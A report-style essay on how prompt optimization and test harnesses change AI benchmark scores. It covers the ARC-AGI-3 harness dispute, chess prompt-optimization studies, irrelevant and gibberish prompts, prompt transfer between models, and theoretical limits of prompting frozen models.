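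But giving models the same prompt does not guarantee that they are tested under the same conditions. A prompt that doesn't ask for reasoning favours models that reason anyway, as the MedCalc-Bench result shows. A shared prompt can also suit one model better. When Jeong and colleagues gave both models in each pair the prompt chosen for the medical model, the shared prompt helped make medical training look more useful than it was.

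Sadjoli and colleagues argue that a company choosing a model should optimize first and compare afterwards, because it will optimize the prompt before using the model anyway. Their proposal changes what the comparison maximizes:

shared prompt: choose the model M with the highest score(M, P)

optimized prompts: choose the model M with the highest score(M, P_M)

Here P is the common prompt and P_M is the prompt that an optimizer found for model M. On GSM8K, a company that relied on scores from the HELM prompt would have picked Gemini 2.0 Flash over GPT-4o and given up about six points. The optimized score is the better guide for a company choosing a model, as long as it comes from held-out questions.

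Its weakness is that P_M is only the best prompt a particular search found. A model may rank low because the optimizer failed on it, as MIPROv2 did with Llama on MMLU-Pro. Comparisons therefore need equal search budgets and preferably several optimizers. Aali and colleagues warn that leaderboards with optimized prompts could encourage gaming unless they standardize the kinds of prompt allowed, report the search budget or summarize results over several prompts.

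They recommend that public leaderboards report several prompts for each model, which seems the best compromise. In their data, two columns, one without a request for reasoning and one with it, would show most of what a larger set of prompts would. The second column would be easy to add, since the request needs no labelled examples and the prompts found by search were more than ten times as long.

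### Best-effort scores for judging risk

Safety testers need a different score because their main concern is not to underestimate a model. The British AI Security Institute's protocol and the European Union's Code of Practice both call for strong elicitation, and neither limits it to a prompt shared by all models. A tester following that approach should try several methods and use the highest result that holds up on new questions.

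Qwen3 4B's results on MedCalc-Bench show the danger of relying on one prompt. The model scored 4.7% with the HELM prompt and 22.7% with reasoning and examples chosen by a search. If the task had been dangerous, the first score alone would have suggested that the model could hardly do it. The search was also inexpensive and the model small, so a well-funded attacker could try much harder.

Best-effort scores are less suitable for comparing developers. A tester who spends a month on one model and a day on another learns a lower bound on what each can do, but not which is more capable. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because a search can miss a better prompt, as GEPA did on competition mathematics. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by reporting how many prompts they tried and how much computation and labelled data they used.

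### ARC-AGI-3 with two test setups

The dispute over fixed and adapted conditions became public in 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. A model receives each screen as text, chooses an action, and must work out the rules and goal itself. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The software around the model, called a harness, controls how much of the game so far the model sees before each move. In this report, the harness counts as part of the prompting strategy.

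In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes this to the harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. The model could still see past moves with brief notes, but once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarizes the history when it grows too long. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output text. For comparison, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

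OpenAI recommends that everyone compare models with these settings, since its products use them. It has an obvious interest in that recommendation, but the settings do match how customers use the model. ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standardized approach without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

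By September, ARC Prize was testing models both ways. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and summarizing long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores at each level of reasoning effort.

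| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The score depended heavily on reasoning effort with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter, and every run with the adapter cost less. The adapter seems to do more than preserve private reasoning, because it added 61.5 points even with reasoning effort set to none. Better access to the game's history may explain much of that gain.

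The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws the opposite conclusion in its headline, but the adapter contains no information about the games. It preserves the model's earlier observations, actions and reasoning, much as a human player remembers earlier moves. If we hold fixed only the help that comes from outside the model, as the fairer version of Harding and Sharadin's test requires, the adapted score is good evidence of the model's own ability to learn these games. The standard score is still useful as a narrower measure of how well the model performs when it must decide for itself what to write down.

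ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as measuring different things. It thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and its testing policy promises to report the results separately and label the harness used for each. It distinguishes results obtained with outside tools more sharply. In a third setup, Astra could run code and wrote its own programs for each game, including a maze solver. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human testers had no such help.

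Reporting scores from each harness separately also makes progress easier to measure. Scores rose from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% in under two months, but both the model and the setup changed. On ARC Prize's standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, so about 55 of the 92 points were gained without the adapter.

The same gap appeared with the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also attributes the 100% to the provider adapter. But the summary list in ARC Prize's *Results* gives the 100% without naming the setup, so a reader who sees only that list could easily compare it with a score from the standard setup.

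Which company's model comes first depends on the harness. On the list, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 100% to 97.7%. On the standard harness, Fable 5.2 scored 79% (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, November 2026), almost nine points more than Astra. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the 2.3-point gap is weak evidence that either model is better at the games when both can use their full history.

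## What optimized prompts contain and where their gains carry over

The text of an optimized prompt can help explain where a gain came from, which the score alone can't show. People can read the prompt directly, unlike the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. A short prompt without task content, such as OPRO's "Break this down", suggests that the model already had the capability, while a page of rules or solved examples suggests that the gain came from engineering the prompt for the task.

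A model may ignore much of an optimized prompt, so reading the prompt is not enough to tell which parts raise the score. Researchers can check by deleting parts and measuring the score again. They can also try the prompt on another model or a broader task to see whether the gain carries over.

### Six optimizers on chess puzzles

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, October 2026) applied six prompt optimizers to eight models. It used 1,118 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, half to search for better prompts and half for the final test. The model receives each position as a line of text, with a list of every legal move, and must reply with one move. Each puzzle takes one to five moves and counts as solved only if every move matches the published solution.

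Every search started from the sentence "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The meta-model was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved 55.4% of the test puzzles, far more than any of the eight models being optimized. The table gives each model's average over three runs, using the optimizer that worked best for that model.

| Model | Starting prompt | Best optimizer | Optimized prompt | Significant gain |
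|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.84% | SIMBA | 5.90% | No |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.27% | GEPA | 9.30% | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.47% | GEPA | 10.44% | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.63% | GEPA | 12.28% | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.49% | GEPA | 16.28% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.30% | SIMBA | 33.87% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.72% | None | – | No |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.90% | SIMBA | 32.74% | No |

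Flash Lite gained 7.57 points, or about 42 puzzles, and overtook two models that started ahead of it. The other three significant gains were only 10 or 11 puzzles each. Lesort and colleagues did not adjust their significance tests for the number of comparisons. By chance alone, about two of the 43 comparisons would have been significant, but 14 were, so luck cannot explain the overall pattern. The smaller gains are less certain, however, because the tests do not account for luck in the choice of puzzles.

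Optimization can also lower a score. One optimizer, which only adds solved examples, took Luna from 31.7% to 23.2%, a drop larger than Flash Lite's gain. Luna normally produces about 1,500 tokens for each move, but the examples show only the move itself. They may have made Luna reason less, as answer-only examples did in Ariel and colleagues' arithmetic tests, but the study doesn't report the length of Luna's replies after the examples were added.

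### What the best chess prompts contained

SIMBA compares a model's successful and failed attempts, then adds either a rule or a successful attempt to the prompt. Its three prompts for Flash Lite averaged 930 characters, of which about 78% were examples and 22% chess guidance. The one that Lesort and colleagues print in full contains only the original sentence and three solved positions, so the other two must have contained more guidance than the average.

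Three positions cannot teach a model chess, and SIMBA takes its examples from the model's own successes. Both facts favour the view that the model already had the capability. Extra written reasoning probably does not explain the gain, because Flash Lite answered in about 14 tokens with the starting prompt and the required format still allowed only a move.

The examples may still have given Flash Lite a hint about the test. All three solutions are checks, and in one a rook captures a knight and delivers checkmate. A model that learned from them to try checks first would solve more puzzles of this kind without understanding chess any better. Most of the improvement across Flash Lite, DeepSeek and Qwen came from puzzles with a forced mate in two moves and from short puzzles generally, which fits this explanation. Three examples whose solutions were not checks would have tested it, but the study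 has no such comparison.

Better formatting could explain a smaller part of the gain. With the starting prompt, 4.9% of Flash Lite's answers were illegal moves or unreadable. If all of these had been legal and right as often as its other answers, its score would have risen by roughly one to three points.

GEPA's winning prompts were longer, averaging between 2,100 and 3,600 characters for the four models it suited best. They combined chess instructions with formatting rules and a persona. Much of this advice came from outside the tested model. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the prompts, and the researchers' feedback after a legal but wrong move included advice to recheck "forcing checks, captures, threats, and replies". These prompts are better evidence for the task-engineering reading, although they added only about two points to any model's score.

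### Separating instructions from examples

On chess, the two optimizers that only add examples raised Flash Lite's score to 32.4% and 33.2%. The one that only rewrites instructions reached 29.1%, with large differences between runs, and GEPA reached 27.0%. By this rough comparison, most of the available gain did not require written chess advice.

*Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested this more systematically with PaLM 2 on a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. A stronger version of PaLM 2 helped write the instructions. The examples were three of the tested model's own correct answers, including any reasoning it had written. Each search could test 32 candidates, and the last result in the table used twice as many because it combines two searches.

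| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 60.3% |
| Best optimized instructions, no examples | 68.1% |
| Original instruction, three random examples | 66.9% |
| Original instruction, best optimized examples | 72.9% |
| Optimized instructions and optimized examples | 77.3% |

Optimized examples added 12.6 points and optimized instructions added 7.8. Random examples added 6.6, so about half of the gain from optimized examples came from choosing the right ones. On MMLU, optimized instructions improved scores more on the questions used in the search than on the test questions. With optimized examples, the original instruction scored 72.8% and optimized instructions scored 72.3%.

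The model had written the examples itself, so they could not contain a method it was unable to produce. On puzzles about who is lying, the best examples raised PaLM 2's accuracy from 55% to 97%. In one of them, the model goes through the speakers in order and works out whether each is telling the truth. PaLM 2 evidently could carry out this procedure, but it did not use it reliably until the prompt included a worked example. The answer key showed which of the model's attempts were worth copying. This is some of the best evidence that a large gain can come from skill the model already had.

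Examples can also lead a model to reason less. On a sarcasm task, the best examples gave direct answers, and PaLM 2 did the same even though the prompt's instruction was "We should move forward in stages." Accuracy rose from 73% to 87%.

### When the instruction is not what works

An optimizer meant to write instructions may put examples into them. Wan and colleagues found this in a prompt for choosing which of two phrases has its adjectives in the right order. The prompt begins with a list of adjective types and a memory aid, then works through several solved questions. The full prompt scored 84.5%, compared with 71.0% without the solved questions and 80.5% with the solved questions alone.

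The instructions in that prompt also contradict each other, since the list puts opinion before size and the memory aid reverses that order. The explanation of grammar is a misleading guide to why the prompt worked.

*APO-DD* (2026) describes a similar case in a system for separating the conversations in a group chat. The researchers told the optimizer to change only how the chat was laid out, but it added brief task instructions to the layout. An optimizer's stated purpose is therefore poor evidence of what its prompts contain.

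A prompt can be hard to interpret even when its text is available. For example, Cho and colleagues compared prompts from their optimizer, GFlowPO, with short manual ones on Gemma-7B, a small Google model. In one task, the model judged whether two sentences describe the same event. The manual prompt began "Rate from 0 (definitely not) to 5 (perfectly)" and scored 20.0%. GFlowPO's prompt named each step of the scale, including "2 - possibly 3 - probably 4 - almost perfectly", and scored 50.0%.

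Cho and colleagues conclude that GFlowPO discovers task-specific rules, but much of the 30-point gain probably came from learning the benchmark's answer format. The scoring program accepted only exact matches, so Gemma probably lost many points with the manual prompt for giving answers in the wrong words. The new prompt spells out labels that the manual one left implicit, although it omits the top score of 5. Those labels explain little about how to compare sentences.

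GFlowPO raised the score on the adjective task from 56.5% to 73.0%. The manual prompt was "Which sentence has the correct adjective order?" The optimized prompt begins "Rearrange the adjective and the noun in each input", which misdescribes the task. It then gives an example in which "awful gold knife" is correct and "gold awful knife" is not. Given Wan and colleagues' findings on the same kind of question, that example may account for most of the gain.

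In another case, GFlowPO's best prompt for a subtraction task included an instruction to subtract a further 8 from every result. Following it would have produced wrong answers, but Gemma answered all 100 test questions correctly. It must have relied on a correct example in the prompt, in which 84 and 16 give 68, or on its own knowledge of what to do with two numbers in such a task.

### Irrelevant and meaningless prompts

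In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for irrelevant prompts that raise scores, which should not exist if prompts work only by supplying task knowledge. They banned words connected with each task, such as "equation" for mathematics and "diagnosis" for medicine, and encouraged mysterious themes such as sealed chambers and hidden signals. The prompts still had to ask for a direct answer and specify the form of its last line.

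With these prompts, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks, including MedQA. It averaged 59.8% with "Let's think step by step" and 68.0% with prompts from PromptWizard, an optimizer whose prompts can discuss the task. With a single irrelevant prompt for all seven benchmarks, it averaged 73.3%. Batorski and colleagues then replaced most of the prompt with random letters and symbols. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the model scored 55.2% with this gibberish and 41.1% with the best of seven ordinary prompts.

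A gibberish prompt contains no science, so the knowledge behind these answers must have been in Qwen's weights. The size of the gain is less impressive, because the baselines look too low. With the seven ordinary prompts, the model scored between 47% and 83% on GSM8K's school arithmetic, whereas a smaller Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, reached 94% with GFlowPO's prompt. The larger model probably lost many points because its answers ran too long or were hard for the scoring program to read. A prompt requiring a short, clearly marked answer would recover those points, whatever else it contained.

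Formatting may explain only part of the gains. On murder mysteries, a very small Qwen model scored close to chance when the prompt contained only the formatting rule, and did better when the prompt also contained a role and a tone of voice. But the two smallest models did no better on average with irrelevant prompts than with the best ordinary prompt.

Gibberish prompts were also much worse than readable ones at producing a specific behaviour. Readable but irrelevant prompts made Qwen3.5-27B choose option A on nearly every GPQA question, while gibberish prompts did so on only 57%. This suggests that meaningless text can remove something that was limiting the model's performance, but that a prompt needs meaning to direct the model towards a particular answer.

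Few-shot examples can also work after they stop making sense. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reports that deleting words from random examples until they looked like gibberish improved performance on many tasks, matching or beating leading prompt optimizers. Neither human intuition nor existing compression methods reliably identified which words to delete. The deletions added no information about the task, so the improvement is hard to attribute to the prompt teaching the model more about it. But labelled examples guided the search, and the remaining fragments could still contain useful clues.

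### Moving prompts to another model

Lesort and colleagues tested the best chess prompt for each of seven models on the other models in their study. Scores rose in 31 of the 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The researchers had selected the prompts using the same test puzzles, so the results may be slightly too favourable.

Flash Lite's prompt, which produced the largest gain, lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. The prompt found for Jev, one of the weakest models, raised the scores of all seven models other than Jev by between 0.2 and 3.1 points. It raised DeepSeek's score from 14.5% to 17.6%, a larger gain than any optimizer achieved by working on DeepSeek directly.

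Jev chooses from the list of legal moves and doesn't write text, so its prompt could not have raised its score by correcting the answer format or by making it write out more reasoning. The prompt must have changed which moves Jev preferred. Its advice also improved the choices of seven other models, so it probably contains something useful about these puzzles, which is some evidence for the task-engineering reading.

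A prompt that fails to transfer to other models may still have revealed a skill in the model it was optimized for. Flash Lite's examples may have elicited an ability it already had, while interfering with models that did better by reasoning at length. A prompt can be specific to one model because it corrects that model's particular weakness. Transfer is therefore a better test of whether a prompt is generally helpful than of whether it revealed an ability.

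Results on other tasks are just as mixed:

- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) exchanged optimized prompts among 11 models on 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%, and 90.4% of the models' individual answers stayed the same.
- *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) moved prompts made for DeepSeek-V3 to Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. They usually still helped, but by less, and a few scored below the starting prompt.
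- In *APO-DD*, some prompts that had helped a Qwen model separate conversations scored below the starting prompt on a Gemma model.

The length of an example may affect how well it transfers. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut few-shot prompts down to the minimum that still worked for one model, then tried each on five others, and most transferred. The longer ones, with examples of about 90 and 153 tokens, averaged at least 90% on the other models, while one made for a Qwen model failed on all five when the models answered without randomness. A fuller example probably gives any model enough information, whereas a very short one may depend on how a particular model infers what is missing. This conclusion is tentative because the study used only six source models.

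### From puzzles to games

A broader task better tests whether the optimized prompts revealed general chess skill. Lesort and colleagues had three of the improved models play against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, from the normal starting position and eight common openings. They played 30 games with each prompt, and the model made at most ten moves per game.

The researchers scored each legal move by its regret, which is how much worse Stockfish rated it than the best available move. Regret is measured in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn's value, and lower is better. Each pair of figures in the table compares the starting prompt with the optimized one.

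| Model | Mean regret | Median regret | Games lost by checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 56.0 → 52.7 | 8 → 8 | 0 → 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4,608 → 4,517 | 47 → 33 | 9 → 6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 7,094 → 7,030 | 71 → 48 | 14 → 9 |

None of the reductions in mean regret was statistically significant. Flash Lite solved 29% more puzzles with its optimized prompt, but its typical move in a game was no better, and its illegal attempts rose from 5 to 10.

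For DeepSeek and Qwen, the means are almost useless because missing or allowing a forced checkmate counts as a loss of many thousands of centipawns. Their medians and checkmate losses improved, so their prompts may have helped a little. Thirty short games per prompt are too few to reliably detect a modest benefit. The models also reached different positions with each prompt, which makes the comparison less exact.

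Puzzles and opening play also require different skills. A puzzle always has a winning move, while a typical opening position has several reasonable moves and no immediate win. Flash Lite may have become better at finding short combinations but had little chance to use them. If it mainly learned from its examples to look for checks, that habit would help little in most openings. The game results fit both explanations, and neither supports the claim that the prompt revealed a generally stronger chess player.

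## Theory of what a prompt can add to a frozen model

Experiments such as the chess study can only test particular prompts on particular models. Theorists ask what any prompt could make a model do while its weights stay fixed. Some of their results suggest that prompts only select among skills the model learned in training. Others show that a prompt can contain a program that a suitable model runs.

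### Prompts that locate a task

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 presented the model as learning new tasks from examples in its prompt. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, objected that a handful of examples cannot teach a task such as translation. They argued that GPT-3 must already have the vocabulary and grammar of both languages in its weights, so the examples mainly show which learned task to perform. They called this task location.

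A test of this idea used French-to-English translation, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. On Curie, a mid-sized GPT-3 model, OpenAI's prompt format scored 18.7 with no examples and 27.9 with ten. A plainer format, with just "French:", the sentence and "English:", scored 33.3 with no examples, 27.6 with one and 33.4 with ten. The score fell with one example apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story.

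Changing the format therefore helped more than adding ten examples, as task location predicts. But this is only one task, and the result was weaker on a smaller model, where the plain format without examples scored 23.5 and OpenAI's format with ten examples scored 25.1.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Researchers use the term in-context learning for a model's ability to do a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave task location a mathematical form. They assume that every training document follows a hidden pattern, which they call a concept. Short biographies, for example, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer which concept it is reading, and it does the same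 with a prompt:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The prediction is an average of what the model would output under each concept, weighted by how probable the prompt makes that concept.

In a hypothetical case, a model has to continue "Marie Curie was" and can do two tasks that fit, giving a nationality or giving an occupation. With no examples in the prompt, it assigns the nationality task a probability of 20%. It outputs "Polish" 90% of the time if the task is nationality and never if the task is occupation. Each example such as "Albert Einstein was German" is eight times as probable under the nationality task as under the occupation task, so it multiplies the odds of the nationality task by eight.

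| Examples | Odds of nationality to occupation | Probability of nationality task | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% | 18% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 60% |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 85% |
| 3 | 128 to 1 | 99% | 89% |

The score rises by 71 points, although no example mentions Marie Curie. More examples could not raise it above 90%, because they do not improve the model's knowledge of nationalities. If the nationality task had started with a probability of zero, no number of examples would have raised that probability.

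Xie and colleagues proved that predictions become as good as possible with enough examples, if those examples distinguish the right concept clearly enough from others. The proof assumes that the training data contained this concept, so it explains how a prompt could reveal a skill but cannot show that a particular gain came about this way. The researchers also trained small models on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with more and longer examples, but in-context learning failed when the prompts used new concepts.

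Researchers disagree about whether real language models work like this. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes later research in which transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, imitated a Bayesian predictor and also handled kinds of function missing from their training. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a study that reached the opposite conclusion because language models violate the martingale property, a requirement of Bayesian learning. Roughly, this property means that a Bayesian predictor's forecasts should not drift, on average, as it reads more data drawn from its own predictions. The formula is probably best treated as an approximation. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues still find it useful for working out which tasks an optimal prompt can reach, and conclude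 that only changing the weights can overcome some of the limits on prompting.

### Wrong labels and new labels

If examples only help a model locate a task it already knows, their answers need not be correct. "Albert Einstein was Indian" is false, but it still shows that the task is to give a nationality. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this on six models, the largest being GPT-3, with up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones from the same label set. Scores fell by about five points at most, and by an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

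Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups compared. The examples evidently helped mainly by showing the kind of text, the possible answers and the layout. But the labels still had some effect. Random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points on a set of financial news, and labels that were always wrong lowered the same model's score by almost 10 points on classification.

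Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two abilities that Min and colleagues' experiment could not fully distinguish. Task recognition means identifying a known task from the examples, and task learning means picking up a new rule from them. The researchers tested three families of models on 16 classification datasets, with three kinds of label:

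- Correct labels, such as "positive" for a favourable film review, allow both abilities to help.
- Random labels allow only recognition.
- Abstract labels, such as 0 for favourable and 1 for unfavourable, require learning, because the prompt contained no instructions and the researchers reassigned the numbers at random for every test question.

With random labels, accuracy barely changed with model size or the number of examples. Given eight examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about ten points above guessing. With abstract labels, small models did poorly, but large ones improved steadily with more examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones.

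A large model can therefore learn something from a prompt that is not in its weights, which supports the task-engineering reading. The learning here was modest, since a model that already recognizes a favourable review only has to learn that 0 stands for "favourable". Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this could be an advanced form of recognition. Improvement was also slower on the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the abilities to recognize a task and to learn one compete during training, and that models in which they competed more were worse at in-context learning.

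The models in Min's and Pan's experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and none was trained to reason before answering, so the numbers do not describe current models. More recent results suggest that models now need less help recognizing a task. Solved examples lowered o1-preview's score on MedQA, and answer-only examples lowered arithmetic scores in Ariel and colleagues' study. The Bayesian account can explain the arithmetic result, because answer-only examples are also evidence that the task is to answer without working through the problem. Relevant examples still helped GPT-4o-mini in Krazius and colleagues' experiment, but the experiment did not separate recognizing a task from learning it.

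### What a prefix cannot change

Another way to study the limits of prompting is to look at what a prompt does inside the network. A transformer contains many attention heads. For each word, a head takes a weighted average of information from the words so far, and the weights show how much attention each of those words gets. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, examined prefix-tuning, which places trained vectors (lists of numbers) before the input at every layer of the network. Any text prompt placed before the question has an equivalent prefix, so such a prompt cannot do anything that a prefix cannot.

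They showed that a prefix takes some attention for itself and reduces the rest in proportion:

new attention to a word = old attention × (1 − attention taken by the prefix)

Suppose a head divides its attention among three words as 60%, 30% and 10%. If a prefix takes half of the attention, the words get 30%, 15% and 5%. The prefix also adds its own contribution to the head's output, but it cannot change which of the three words gets the most attention, whereas fine-tuning can.

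Petrov and colleagues demonstrated the consequences on very small models. One sorted digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but the best prefix without fine-tuning achieved 0%. A second model had learned four tasks with nothing in the input to indicate which one to do, so its accuracy was about 25% on each. A suitable prefix raised its accuracy on any one of them to at least 90%, which is a clear case of task location.

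A prefix could also combine skills. With a prefix, a model that had learned to sort and to add one as separate tasks reached 93% accuracy on doing both together. It reached only 1% on counting how often each digit appeared, which needed a new skill. Fine-tuning with as many adjustable numbers as the prefix reached 92% on counting, so the prefix's small size alone does not explain its failure.

The formula is exact only within a single layer. A prefix changes the first layer's output, which can change what later layers attend to. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly altered attention patterns in large language models, and that longer prefixes altered them more. The toy results are therefore good evidence that prompting can fail where fine-tuning succeeds, but they do not prove that a prompt cannot teach a large model a new task.

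### Fixed models that a prompt can program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that prompting can be Turing-complete. They designed a single transformer that can compute any function a computer can, given the right finite prompt. The prompt contains a program made of very simple instructions. Each instruction moves along one of two tapes of zeros and ones, writes a digit, jumps to another instruction depending on the current digit, or stops the program. The transformer runs the program and records each step in a chain of thought, from which it can work out the current state of the tapes.

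The transformer works like a general-purpose computer, with the prompt as its program. A finite prompt has to work for infinitely many inputs, so it cannot be a list of answers. The proof requires weights designed for this purpose, exact arithmetic, and attention heads that can attend to only one symbol.

Similar results hold for continuous functions. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that a single attention head with suitable weights can approximate any continuous function, given the right prefix. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shows that short prompts are enough for an eight-layer transformer with a special mathematical function in its first layer.

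In all these proofs, somebody chooses the weights to suit the purpose. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, dropped that requirement. Their one-layer transformer has random weights and no training at all. They showed that a soft prompt, made of vectors instead of words, can make almost any such network approximate any function whose values change gradually enough. The prompt is built from sample inputs x₁ to xₙ with known outputs y₁ to yₙ, and the network combines them approximately as follows:

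estimate at x = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2h²)

Nearby samples get more weight, and h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If the samples are 10 at x = 1 and 20 at x = 3, the estimate at x = 2 is 15. More samples make the estimates more accurate. An untrained network has no skills to reveal, so everything specific to the function comes from the prompt. Of these theoretical results, this one most clearly supports the task-engineering reading.

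### Why the results do not contradict one another

Most of these proofs use vectors, which carry far more information than words and which ordinary users cannot type. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved stricter limits for ordinary text prompts. For some sets of questions, no transformer can be prompted to reliably give every possible set of answers if the answers can be any length and the prompt cannot be vastly longer than they are. As a prompt grows, the question becomes a smaller part of the input, and the outputs for different questions become more alike.

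| Result | Weights | Prompt | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and colleagues, 2023 | Those of any given model | Vectors at every layer | Cannot redirect attention within a layer |
| Petrov and colleagues, 2024 | Chosen to suit the proof | Vectors | Can approximate any continuous function |
| Qiu and colleagues | Designed to run programs | Text containing a program | Can compute any computable function |
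| Hsu and Lai | Random | Vectors built from sample outputs | Can approximate any sufficiently smooth function |
| Yu and colleagues | Those of any given model | One text prompt of limited length | Cannot produce every set of answers |

The two negative results show something that prompts cannot do to a given model, whereas the positive results depend on choosing either the weights or the vectors to make prompting work. Petrov and colleagues explain that their universal model never has to redirect its attention, because the prefix already contains the function in a form that the model's fixed attention can use. A model that has learned only to sort in ascending order may be unable to use such a prefix.

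Hsu and Lai's result is harder to reconcile with that model's failure, because their network had no special design. But they approximate a numerical function at one point, using as many vectors as the desired accuracy requires. The failed prefix had a single vector, and the model had to output a whole sorted list.

Yu and colleagues' limit does not apply to Qiu's transformer because Qiu's attention heads can pick out one symbol however long the prompt is. Yu and colleagues analyse standard attention, in which every word gets some of the attention, so a long prompt can leave little for the question.

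### Why the existence of a prompt proves too little

Under the orthodox definition, which requires only that some prompt works reliably, Qiu's transformer can play perfect chess, because a program for perfect chess exists in principle and would fit in a finite prompt. The conditional analysis doesn't rule this out either, since if the chess position in the finished prompt were changed, the transformer would change its move correctly. Under both definitions, the transformer counts as having an ability that comes from the program in the prompt.

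Nobody has proved that GPT-4 or any current commercial model is universal in this sense. But these models can follow written procedures to some extent, as GPT-4 did when stacking blocks, so the problem arises in practice. A useful test of capability therefore has to restrict which prompts count.

One option is to limit the prompt's length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 15 bits of information (log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15). The answer key to MedQA's 1,273 four-option questions contains 2,546 bits, so about 170 tokens could hold all of it if the model could decode them. "Let's think step by step" is far too short to contain that answer key. So a length limit can exclude lists of answers, but it would still allow a short method, such as a one-line formula for kidney function. The limit is also hard to apply to Medprompt, which writes a new prompt for each question.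 The length counted should include its whole store of solved questions, which could number up to 10,178 for MedQA.

A prompt's length also affects whether its gain carries over to new questions. Yu and colleagues proved that guaranteeing this for every model and task requires a number of example questions roughly proportional to the prompt's length. Their guarantee is very cautious. With the same vocabulary, it requires about 90,000 questions to be 95% sure that the score of any ten-token prompt is within ten points of its true value. By a standard statistical bound, about 185 held-out questions are enough to check one finished prompt.

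Another option is to count only prompts that a reasonable search can find. Yu and colleagues showed that deciding whether a good enough prompt of limited length exists is NP-complete, even for one question and answer. So probably no efficient method works in every case, although many useful prompts are easy to find. But a model's capability would then depend on who was searching. GEPA, for example, missed a better prompt for competition mathematics that another method found. Once someone finds a prompt, anyone can copy it, so a safety tester cannot dismiss it just because it was hard to find.

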